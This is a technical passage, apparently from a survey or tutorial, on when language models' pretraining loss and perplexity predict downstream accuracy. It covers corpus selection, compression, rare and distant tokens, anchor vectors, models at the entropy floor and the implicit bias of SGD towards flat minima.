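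This evidence complements that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues because it concerns accuracy and not just the loss on the answers. But it covers only two closely related designs, small models, and benchmarks easy enough for such models to make progress on. The two designs might not follow the same trend on tasks that only much larger models can do. Lourie and colleagues also say that the correspondence fails when the training data changes, so researchers can use their method to choose between model designs but not corpora.

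### Choosing between corpora

Developers can't reliably compare corpora by measuring each model's loss on held-out text from its own corpus, because each corpus has its own entropy floor and a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to predict. In the table, the Llama model trained on Pile UC had a lower loss on its own kind of text than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu (2.75 against 2.90), but a much higher mean loss on the benchmarks (4.68 against 4.04). Testing both models on the same third text removes the difference in entropy floors, but the result still depends on which text the developer picks, as it did for the Pile UC and C4 models.

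*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) selects pretraining text by relating existing public models' losses on various texts to their downstream performance. It chooses the text on which lower loss goes with better performance. Identifying this text requires no new training runs, and pretraining experiments suggested that even a simple correlation-based version of the method can work.

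*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a related idea to choose the corpus for a family of openly released models. The team considered three mixes of the same sources, which differed mainly in their shares of web text, worked mathematics, and instructions with answers.

The team chose among the three mixes by forecasting how larger models trained on each would score on 13 benchmarks. For each mix, they trained 33 models of between 36 million and 1.5 billion weights and measured their losses on held-out sets from different categories of data. They fitted a law for how each loss falls with the number of weights and tokens, and used it to forecast the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. They then predicted the score on each benchmark with a sparse linear regression on ten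 of the validation losses and the language model's loss on its own generated answers. The fitted coefficients set how much each kind of text counted for each benchmark, whereas an ordinary average would use the text's share of the corpus. The team fitted the regressions to earlier runs of up to 7 billion weights, none of which used the three mixes.

| Mix | Web text | Mathematical reasoning | Instruction data | Measured mean score, 1.5 billion weights | Predicted mean score, 31.2 billion weights |
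|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | between the other two | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The first score column gives measured results for models with 1.5 billion weights, and the second gives forecasts for models with 31.2 billion. The instruction-heavy mix did best and the web-heavy mix worst at the smaller size, but the forecasts reverse that order. The team's explanation is that instruction and mathematical data help at once but models have little more to learn from them after a while, whereas larger models can keep learning from web text because it is more varied. The team chose a mix close to the web-heavy one.

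Nobody trained the other two mixes at the larger size, so the reversal is only a prediction. It extrapolates a fitted law to 20 times the largest model size and about 340 times the largest number of tokens used in the fit. The forecast puts the web-heavy mix first at 3.6 billion weights and keeps the same order at every larger size, so the predicted crossing lies between the measured runs and the smallest forecast. A forecast for the 1.5-billion-weight runs would have shown whether the method reproduces the measured order there. The predicted lead over the math-heavy mix, 0.7 points, is also small for such a long extrapolation. Still, the case shows that one mix's advantage in small runs may not carry over to large ones, even if it held at every checkpoint evaluated.

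If a task's texts followed the same distribution as the mathematical reasoning data, which is a generous assumption, γ would be at least 0.127 for the web-heavy mix and 0.239 for the math-heavy one. For the same excess loss, the loss-dependent term of the bound would then be 27 per cent smaller with the math-heavy mix. The forecast is partly consistent with this, ranking the math-heavy mix first on two benchmarks of mathematical problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, and the web-heavy mix first on the other 11.

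### When the loss on the task's own text falls too

Measuring the loss on text closer to the task does not always correct a misleading average, as Sagawa and Kojima's work on chemical models shows. Before any training on the task, they measured the masked-prediction loss on the benchmarks' own molecules. It fell along with the pretraining loss, whether they enlarged the model, added data or trained for longer.

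Lower loss did not always lead to better predictions of the molecules' properties. Larger models tended to do better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which results levelled off or declined. In the experiment on training time, a model with 4.87 million weights made four passes over 42.4 billion tokens. Its results after fine-tuning peaked before the end of the first pass and then stalled, while it kept getting better at predicting the benchmark molecules.

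The loss fell on both the corpus and the benchmark molecules, so a poor match between them cannot explain this. The reason is probably that the loss measures how well a model fills in hidden symbols in a molecule's string, which depends on which atoms and bonds fit together. One of the benchmarks tests whether the molecule acts against HIV, and the string does not contain that information. In Wang's analysis of linear probes, this would be a compatibility error, which a lower pretraining loss cannot reduce. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by measuring the loss on the answers. That is possible when the answers are text of the kind the model learned to predict, but the masked-prediction model of molecules was not trained on the properties as text.

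### Changes made after pretraining

The claim that models trained on the same text make similar errors assumes that their losses come from ordinary training. Other operations can change the loss in other ways.

One such operation is compression, which makes a trained model cheaper to run. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets many of them to zero. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B with four quantization methods and two pruning methods. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles. They also tested the models on financial classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and on financial question answering, which mostly required calculations from reports and tables.

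| Version | Type | Perplexity on WikiText | Classification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | quantization | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | quantization | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | quantization | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | quantization | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | pruning | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | pruning | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

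Perplexity ranks the six compressed versions correctly for classification but not for question answering. GPTQ has a lower perplexity than AWQ but scores 3.8 points lower on question answering, and AWQ does better on all four question sets. Their losses differ by only about 0.017 nats, and perplexity often fails to rank models correctly when the difference is this small. Large differences were still informative, since the two pruning methods had by far the highest perplexity and the worst scores. But perplexity did not show how much the losses in score varied by task. Wanda lost less than a third of the original's classification score but about two thirds of its question-answering score.

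Five of the methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. When Ye and colleagues replaced the encyclopaedia articles in this sample with examples of financial tasks, SparseGPT regained 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on question answering. Ordinary web text brought no consistent improvement. The choice of text therefore matters in compression, as it does in pretraining. The financial sample differed from the others in both subject and format, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

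Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, continued next-word training of Llama-3-8B on sentences in which a synonym or a broader term replaced a noun, a verb or an adjective. For example, "the tired coach ran home" might become "the tired trainer ran home". They compared each model with its own baseline, trained on the same amount of text but using repeated copies of the original sentences. They measured the change in perplexity, averaged over four kinds of text, and the change in accuracy on seven classification tasks after fine-tuning.

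Perplexity and accuracy tended to improve together, but the correlation was weak. It was 0.38 when a language model chose replacement words to suit the sentence and 0.30 when the words came from a dictionary, so changes in perplexity explain about 14 and 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Some models improved on both measures, some on neither, and others on only one. In sentences from abstracts of scientific papers, replacing verbs tended to raise perplexity, but replacing them with broader terms raised mean accuracy by 4.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, GLUE, whose 30.9-point gain added 4.4 points to the mean over seven tasks, so individual reversals like this one are weak evidence. The weak correlation across all the models is better evidence that a small change in average perplexity is a poor guide to a small change in accuracy.

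### Common words and rare words

Averaging over tokens also gives most of the weight to common words. Kim (2025) found in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* that the 2,500 most common words make up about 74 per cent of FineWeb-Edu and account for nearly three quarters of a model's total loss.

Kim increased the tokenizer's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while keeping the text, the training and the main body of the model the same. Because a larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, Kim added up the loss over the tokens of each word and compared losses per word. For a model with 85 million weights, not counting its word vectors, the average loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, even though the model became much worse at rare words. The loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by about 0.1, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest rose from 11.2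 to 13.4, so the model typically gave a correct rare word about a ninth of the probability it had before.

Benchmark accuracy also improved. The same 2,500 words make up 76 to 78 per cent of the tokens in three question-answering benchmarks and about 72 per cent in a fourth, PIQA, which concerns everyday physical tasks. The benchmarks resemble the corpus in this respect, so a gain on common words carries over to them. This may help explain why a single average loss predicts downstream performance as well as it does, even though each task draws on its own small part of the corpus.

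The explanation also implies that average loss should be a poor guide to tasks that depend on rare words. Earlier researchers had found that machine translation quality falls when token frequencies are more uneven. Kim suggests that this is because common words in one language are often rare in the other's text, and because the usual score penalises each missing word of the target sentence. Questions about particular drugs, places or people may also depend on a rare word, though Kim did not test such tasks separately. Making the model larger did not involve the same trade-off. In the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same data with the same settings, larger models had lower loss on common words without higher loss on rare ones.

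### Words that depend on distant text

Averaging over tokens causes the most difficulty with long documents, where most words are predictable from the few sentences before them. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 can be predicted only from something many pages earlier, such as the name of a character or a figure in a contract. One model uses the earlier passage and gives these tokens a probability of 0.95, while another cannot and gives them 0.05. The second model's loss is higher by log 19, or 2.94 nats, on each of the 50 tokens, but by only 0.015 nats on average over the document, which raises a perplexity of 7.4 to about 7.5. If the second model's loss were 0.02 nats lower on the other tokens, it would have the lower perplexity.

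Researchers usually measure long-context perplexity with a sliding window, as *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) explains. They have the model predict each token from at most the K tokens before it, then average the losses within each document and then across all documents. Unlike this average, the separate token losses show which tokens benefit from a larger K.

Tests on real models agree with the example. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models adapted to long texts on perplexity and on tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Perplexity was inconsistent with performance on most of the tasks. LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had similar perplexity to the three adapted models. The paper's explanation is that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses nearby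 text.

Fang and colleagues proposed a different average, LongPPL, in 2025. They argued that perplexity fails on long texts because it averages over unrepresentative tokens, not because log probability is a bad measure. LongPPL compares a model's predictions given long and short context and gives more weight to the tokens that the long context helps predict. In the example, it would emphasise the 50 tokens on which the two models differ.

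*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees that the choice of tokens is a problem but argues that the measure itself is also flawed. On the first point, it shows that a model can make a confident mistake on a text while its average loss on that text is arbitrarily close to zero. For instance, if a model gives the right token a probability of one in a million at one position out of 10,000 and is almost certain of the right token everywhere else, its average loss is only about 0.0014 nats, even though that one position may contain the answer to the question.

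On the second point, it finds that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, especially on long texts. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. Its average loss is 0.93 nats. Another model always gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and a wrong word 0.55, for a loss of 0.80. The second model has the lower loss, even though its top choice is always wrong and the first model's is right nine times out of ten. Choosing better tokens to average over would not remove this effect, because it comes from the logarithm's heavy penalty on confident errors.

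A measure designed for long texts can do worse on short ones. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for judging different ways of writing out the steps of a solution, using Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well these ways of writing worked, while two versions of LongPPL reached 0.60 and 0.62. The solutions fit within the short context of both versions, so LongPPL had hardly any distant text to emphasise.

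## Models with the same loss and different downstream accuracy

Models with equal loss can still differ even if the loss is averaged over better-chosen text. Suppose that two models have both reached the entropy floor, so after every passage in the text both give the true probability to every possible next word. Their predictions are then identical, but their representations may differ, because many different vectors lead to the same probabilities. A linear probe uses the vectors, so it may succeed on one model and fail on the other.

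The last step of the computation shows how this can happen. A model gives each word a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of −3, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities, because subtracting 5 from every logit shrinks all the exponentials by the same factor, which the division cancels.

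### A low loss and a failed classifier

Wu, Lee and Ge (2023), in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, asked when a low loss makes the representation itself useful. They assume that the true probability of a masked word has the same log-linear form as a model's prediction:

p(w | context) ∝ exp(f\*(context)·φ\*(w)).

Here f\* can be any function of the context, and φ\*(w) is a fixed vector for each word. The trained model has its own f and φ. The downstream task is to sort texts into two classes, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the true logits of a few relevant words. The sum is never close to zero, so no text is ambiguous. Even for this simple task, a low loss does not guarantee that the trained model's logits can be used to solve it.

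An error on a rare word can change a classifier's label while barely changing the loss. Suppose that after some review the word "exquisite" has a probability of 0.00001, and that its logit has weight 1 in a classifier that gives the review a score of 5. If a model's only error is that its logit for "exquisite" is 10 too low, the score becomes −5, which gives the wrong label. The model now gives the word a probability of about one in two billion, but the word occurs there so rarely that the excess loss is only about 0.00009 nats. In general, Wu and colleagues show that lowering the logit of a word with probability p by an amount s raises the loss by at most 2sp.

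The bound of Saunshi and colleagues avoids this problem because its classifier adds up probabilities, and a word with a probability of 0.00001 adds almost nothing. A linear classifier on the representation in effect adds up logits, so a fall in probability from 0.00001 to one in two billion counts about as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.00002.

In practice, a developer would train a new classifier on the model's representation. If the logit were 10 too low after every text, the classifier could correct for it by adding a constant. The error would reduce the new classifier's accuracy only if it varied from text to text, but the loss is just as insensitive to errors of that kind.

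Wu and colleagues regard such sensitivity to rare words as unnatural, since it should make no difference to a label whether a word has a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰. They therefore change the classifier so that it ignores any logit below a threshold:

score = Σ a(w) max(0, z(w) − b(w)),

where z(w) is the logit, b(w) the threshold and a(w) the weight. Now the shift in the logits causes trouble. If the threshold is 1, a logit of 2 contributes to the score. When a model subtracts 5 from all its logits, none of them passes the threshold and the score is zero for every text, although the probabilities and the loss are exactly the same as before. New thresholds could compensate for a constant shift. Nothing in the loss prevents the shift from differing between texts, however, so thresholds that suit the labelled examples may fail on new ones.

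### The anchor vector

To rule out the second failure, the representation must contain something that moves with the shift. Wu and colleagues propose that it does. They set aside the few likeliest words after each passage, or the words relevant to the task, and call the rest bulk words. Their hypothesis is that one fixed vector v₀, the anchor vector, satisfies

f(context)·v₀ ≈ log Σ exp(z(w)), summed over the bulk words,

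after every passage. Subtracting this quantity from a word's logit leaves approximately the logarithm of the word's probability divided by the total probability of the bulk words. A shift changes both terms equally and cancels out. The result, f·(φ(w) − v₀), is still a linear function of the representation, so a simple classifier can use it.

With an anchor vector in both the true distribution and the trained model, Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the classifier with thresholds:

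share of texts misclassified ≤ 288ε / (γ p² Γ²).

As before, ε is the excess loss and γ measures how well the corpus covers the task's texts. The number p is the smallest total probability that the bulk words have after any passage. Γ is the margin (the smallest distance between any text's true score and zero) divided by the product of the number of relevant words and the largest weight.

The bound is proportional to ε, whereas the bound of Saunshi and colleagues depends on √ε. The difference comes from the margin. Because every text is some distance from the boundary, a model can misclassify a text only if its predictions for that text are off by at least a certain amount, so a small average error allows only a few misclassified texts. The required loss is no easier to reach, though. With γ = 0.1, p = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the bound is 2,880ε, so it guarantees an error rate below 10 per cent only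 if the excess loss is below 0.000035 nats.

Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on four sizes of GPT-2 and three of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, using about 70,000 tokens of encyclopaedia text. For each model they found the vector v₀ that best predicts the logarithm of the bulk sum, which is typically around 10. The table gives the mean squared error of that prediction when the bulk excludes no words, the 100 most likely words, or the 10,000 most likely words.

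| Model | Weights | None excluded | 100 excluded | 10,000 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 625.8 | 665.2 | 727.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.73 | 0.074 | 0.0022 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.065 | 0.0019 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.0006 |
| OPT-350M | 350 million | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.0006 |

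Four of the seven models have a good anchor vector, two have a poor one, and the smallest GPT-2 has none. But Saunshi and colleagues found that linear probes on the smallest GPT-2's representation did well, so a model does not need an anchor vector to get good downstream results.

The good fits also support the theorem less than they appear to. The approximation improves as more of the likely words leave the bulk, but the remaining words then have a smaller total probability p, and the bound grows as 1/p². The theorem requires a small error after every passage, while the table shows only the average error. It also requires an anchor vector in the true distribution, which nobody can inspect. Wu and colleagues did not check whether models with a better anchor vector do better on downstream tasks, and they do not know why the vector exists. A low loss does not imply that one exists, and it seems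 to be a by-product of how these networks are built and trained.

### What nearly identical predictions determine

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) restates an earlier theorem about when two models with softmax outputs must have equivalent representations. Suppose their representations have the same length, the models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and neither their representations nor their word vectors leave any direction of the space unused. Then one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, so any linear probe on one model can be matched by a linear probe on the other.

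The theorem doesn't hold when the predictions are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct a model whose word vectors all have the same length and point in different directions. They make a second model by swapping the positions of the word vectors and moving each context's representation along with its most likely word. As the word vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same word after every context, and the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero. But the contexts remain arranged differently, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained to classify small photographs had about the same accuracy but quite different representations.

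This construction depends on the next word being nearly certain, which is uncommon in ordinary text. Several words are plausible after most passages, and a model whose loss is near the minimum has to match the ratios between their probabilities, which restricts the representation much more. Errors on rare words still add almost nothing to the loss, as in the example of Wu and colleagues.

The condition about unused directions also matters, and a model can meet it only if its vocabulary has at least as many tokens as its representation has dimensions. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of 768 to 1,600 dimensions. In a model with fewer tokens than dimensions, the output layer uses only some directions of the representation, and the others can vary without affecting any prediction.

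### Experiments at the entropy floor

When comparing models with equal loss, it helps to know the lowest possible loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* uses artificial text because the rules that generate it also give the true probability of every masked word, from which this minimum can be calculated.

| Source of the text | Entropy floor (nats) | Vocabulary | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
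| Random grammar, sentences of up to 32 symbols | 3.196 | 200 | Name the grammatical category, out of 50, that covers a stretch of 32 (task A), 16 (B) or 8 (C) symbols |
| Hidden Markov model with 100 states, sequences of up to 16 symbols | 3.758 | 200 | Name the 6th or the 10th hidden state |
| The 125-million-weight OPT model, sentences of up to 24 tokens | 1.865 | 2,000 | Judge film reviews (SST-2), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) |

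They generated between 10 million and 200 million sentences from each source, enough to rule out overfitting. They trained transformers of 2 to 730 million weights on the grammar and OPT text, and recurrent networks on the hidden Markov text, until the loss stopped falling. They use "saturation regime" for models that have reached the lowest achievable loss. Most of their downstream tests were linear probes on the representations of all the tokens in a sentence.

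Accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had converged. In runs with stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, accuracy rose by a further 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov text. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's tendency to drift towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

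At almost the same loss, larger models did better in linear probes than smaller ones, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Part of the gain may come from information stored in directions of the representation that don't affect the loss. The transformers' representations ranged from 64 to 1,536 numbers per token, so the larger models had plenty of room for such information on the grammar text, which has only 200 symbols. The OPT text had more tokens in its vocabulary than any representation had numbers, and the gain there was the smallest. The three kinds of text differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to expect gains of 7 points from models with ordinary vocabularies.

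The researchers also used adversarial training to try to produce a model with low pretraining loss but poor downstream accuracy. At each step, they fitted a linear classifier to part of the downstream data, then changed the network to raise that classifier's error on another part while keeping the pretraining loss low. They compared the result with a 235-million-weight network of the same design trained with AdamW, the usual algorithm.

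| Source of the features | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model scored about 7 points lower on both tasks, although its loss was only 0.002 nats higher. On task B it did worse than an ordinarily trained model with 9 million weights. The experiment proves that such models exist within a standard design, but it doesn't show how often they arise, because no developer would train a model this way.

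The bound of Saunshi and colleagues allows gaps of this size. The corpus and the downstream tasks have the same distribution here, so γ = 1. Even if the classifier needed weights no larger than 2, the loss-dependent term would be 0.25 for the ordinary model, whose excess loss is 0.008 nats, and 0.28 for the adversarial one.

### A perfect predictor with poor features

The lookup table in the last row is a hypothetical model whose representation of each token is the list of true probabilities for that position. A large enough transformer could implement it, but the researchers did not need to build one because they could calculate the probabilities and train a linear classifier on them directly. The lookup table has the lowest possible loss, but it scored 18.7 points below the ordinary transformer on task A and did worse than every ordinarily trained transformer on task B.

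This result counts against the natural-task account of Saunshi and colleagues, which holds that pretrained models do well because they approximate the true word probabilities. If nothing else mattered, features that consist of the exact probabilities should be at least as good as a trained model's. But a linear classifier with perfect information about masked words got 29 per cent of task A wrong, while the transformer got only 10 per cent wrong. The classifier's high error suggests that the task is probably not natural with a small τ, in which case their theorem guarantees little for it. The theorem is still true, but it cannot account for the transformer's success.

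The size of the gap is less certain because the lookup table is a weak baseline. Evidence about a hidden category accumulates by multiplying probabilities, or adding their logarithms. A linear classifier can add but not multiply, so it would make better use of log probabilities. A model with a softmax output layer would also have to store something like log probabilities, since applying the softmax to probabilities does not give them back. Including a table of log probabilities in the experiment would have separated two possible reasons for the transformer's lead. The transformer may hold the same information in a more convenient form, or it may have learned parts of the grammatical structure that no single prediction reveals.

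### Model shape

No one can train a model to the lowest possible loss on natural text, so evidence from real models comes from pairs whose losses are close, or in which the model with the lower loss does worse downstream. The first large body of this evidence concerned model shape. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion weights to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks. Perplexity depended on the number of weights and hardly at all on the number of layers, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but downstream scores depended on both.

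In their clearest example, Tay and colleagues cut an 11-billion-weight design from 24 layers to 12 and deepened a 3-billion-weight design from 24 layers to 32. The shallow model had better perplexity, but the deep one scored higher after fine-tuning on all three benchmarks: 86.9 against 85.1 on GLUE, 79.9 against 76.5 on the harder SuperGLUE, and 89.5 against 88.1 on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. They don't dispute that much larger models generally do better, but they argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where this trend is little help.

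Later work found the same pattern in other designs. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) found designs that had about the same perplexity as the standard transformer but did much worse on downstream tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 layers with representations of 2,048 numbers, and the other had 256 layers with representations of 1,024. The shallow, wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

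*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared models within five groups. The models in each group had the same design, size and amount of data, and differed only in weight decay. Lower loss usually went with better downstream results. But in three of the groups, some models with similar loss performed differently downstream, and in three, a model with lower loss did worse than one with higher loss.

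### Eleven recipes for one model

A more recent case shows how small such differences can be. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for comparing model designs, trained a one-billion-weight model 11 times on about 150 billion tokens. They varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the amount of text in each step. The final losses ranged from 2.488 to 2.512. They compared the recipe with the lowest loss and two close alternatives on seven measures:

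| Pretraining loss | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU humanities (%) | MMLU social sciences (%) | MMLU science and mathematics (%) | Basic coding skills (%) | MBPP, short programs (bits per byte) | Minerva Math (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4878 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 60.7 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| 2.4933 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 64.3 | 0.588 | 0.607 |
| 2.4958 | 27.2 | 25.9 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 63.8 | 0.600 | 0.616 |

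The percentages are accuracies. The last two columns give the loss on the correct answer, so lower is better. On every measure, a recipe with a higher pretraining loss beat the recipe with the lowest, but which recipe did so varied by measure.

The table alone makes the loss look less useful than it is. The first four measures are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Scores from guessing on 1,000 such questions would typically vary by about 1.4 points, so most of these differences mean little. The model seems not to have learned the question format yet. In a separate set of tests, its score on ARC questions rose from 26.5 to 67.2 after further training on 10 billion tokens of long documents. The two measures in bits per byte differ by half a per cent or less between the first two recipes. Only the coding score differs by several points on a test the model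 could do.

Wang and colleagues also gave all 11 versions a broader set of tests, covering mathematics, multiple-choice questions and free-answer questions. The recipe with the lowest loss, which they chose, came second with 27.9 points, just behind one with 28.0. Across the 11 versions, the correlation between loss and overall score is −0.83, which is strong for models whose losses all lie within 1 per cent of each other. In a linear fit, the score rises by about 0.4 points for each 0.01-nat reduction in loss, and the versions scatter around the line by about 0.2 points. In these runs, a loss difference of 0.01 nats was therefore informative on average, but a difference of 0.002 nats was not.

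Smaller models give noisier results. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* began with ten benchmarks and dropped five because they did not separate its 150-million-parameter models. On the other five, the model with the highest mean accuracy, 43.3 per cent, had the third-lowest loss, at 3.870 compared with 3.792 for the lowest.

### Why equal-loss models usually match

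These results seem to conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same text with similar losses also have similar losses on benchmark answers. Part of the explanation is that the benchmark losses match only approximately. Their Llama and Mamba models, at two sizes and on three corpora, form six pairs with practically identical losses on text like their training data. In four pairs, the mean benchmark losses differed by 0.02 to 0.09 nats, and neither architecture was consistently better. But in the two pairs trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss was lower by 0.16 and 0.18 nats. A difference of 0.18 nats means that Mamba gave the right answers about 20 per cent more probability, on a geometric average. The gap appeared at both sizes, so it is probably not due to chance in a single run.

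How closely loss tracks downstream accuracy also depends on how far the loss is from its floor. The ordinary transformer on the grammar text had an excess loss of 0.008 nats. The 10-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation from the Chinchilla law had about 60 times as much. A model that far from the floor still makes many prediction errors, and training that removes them both lowers the loss and improves most downstream results. Near the floor, hardly any of these errors remain, and changes in the representation no longer show up in the loss. The gains after convergence and the largest effects of model size occurred near the floor. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models only up to the most efficient amount of data for their size, so those models remained far from the floor.

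But saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because the results on shape and weight decay also come from models that were far from the floor. The kind of test probably matters as much. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the loss on benchmark answers, which measures the model's predictions, and the pretraining loss constrains those predictions. If two models gave the same next-word probabilities after every passage, including the questions, they would get identical results on any test of this kind, even if their representations had nothing in common. Linear probes and fine-tuning start from the representation, so they could give different results for the same two models. The gaps at the entropy floor came mainly from linear probes, and those of Tay and colleagues came from fine-tuning, while the scatter of 0.2 points in the ArchSpace runs came from prompting.

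This division is not strict. Prompted questions may be unlike anything in the corpus, and the loss gives little information about predictions on such questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a study in which starting with a shallow model and gradually adding layers changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. They also suggest that different architectures trained on the same text may learn very similar representations, but leave the question open. Linear probes on their Llama and Mamba pairs would test this directly, since each pair has the same training text and nearly the same loss.

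## Why training may pick the more transferable solution

Transformers of the same design reached almost the same loss under ordinary and adversarial training but learned different features, so the loss can't explain the difference. The training algorithm evidently reaches some weight settings more readily than others that predict equally well. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it comes from the algorithm, not from any term in the loss.

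*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* attributes the bias towards more transferable solutions to noise in stochastic gradient descent. This algorithm computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of text, moves the weights slightly downhill, and repeats with a new batch, so the slope varies from step to step. According to the paper, once a model has reached the minimum pretraining loss, this variation pushes it towards flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and flatter minima tend to transfer better.

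### Noise at the entropy floor

In many classification problems, gradient noise disappears once the network labels every training image correctly and with full confidence, because the gradient is then zero on every batch and the weights stop moving. A language model never reaches this point, because even perfect probabilities leave the next word uncertain.

Suppose that after some passage the next word is "good" with probability 0.9 and "bad" with probability 0.1. The model's probability q for "good" depends on a single number z, the difference between the two logits. The slope of the loss with respect to z is q − 1 if the next word is "good" and q if it is "bad". For a perfect model these are −0.1 and 0.9. They average to zero, since 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, but each word still pushes z up or down. The variance of the slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

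The second derivative of the loss, which measures its curvature, is q(1 − q), also 0.09. The two numbers agree at every minimum where the model gives the true probabilities. With many weights, the covariance matrix of the single-example slopes equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Statisticians know this as the Bartlett identity, and it holds because probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating Σ q(w) = 1 twice with respect to the weights gives

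Σ q ∇log q (∇log q)ᵀ = −Σ q ∇²log q.

When q is the true distribution, the left side is the covariance of the slopes and the right side is the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

The identity fails when the model's probabilities are wrong. If the model in the example gives "good" a probability of 0.5, the variance of the slope is still 0.09, but the curvature is 0.25.

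### How noise moves the weights

To see why such noise favours flat regions, let z be the product of two weights, a and b, as in a tiny network with two layers. The model is perfect whenever ab = log 9, or about 2.20. These settings form a curve of minima that all give the same predictions but differ in curvature. Along this curve, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries, a measure of total curvature) is 0.09(a² + b²). It is 1.47 at a = 4 and b = 0.55, and 0.40 at a = b = 1.48.

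A training step with learning rate η, on a word for which the slope is g, changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Multiplying out the squares shows that

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

Upward and downward pushes cancel in z, but both shrink the difference between a² and b², because the shrinkage depends on g² and not on the sign of g. The weights therefore drift towards a = b, the flattest point on the curve. Because g² averages about 0.09, a learning rate of 0.1 halves the difference roughly every 770 steps, and a learning rate of 0.05 takes four times as long. If the next word were certain, g would be zero at the minimum and the drift would stop.

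The general theorem has the same form. Let θ stand for all the weights and Γ for the set of minima. As the learning rate η shrinks, the distribution of the weights after K/η² steps approaches the solution at time K of

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr[∇²L(θ)],

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along Γ. A model that has reached a minimum thus makes a second, much slower descent on the trace of the Hessian, without leaving the set of minima. For the two-weight example, the equation gives the same rate of shrinking as the direct calculation. With B examples in each batch, the factor ¼ becomes 1/(4B), so larger batches slow the drift.

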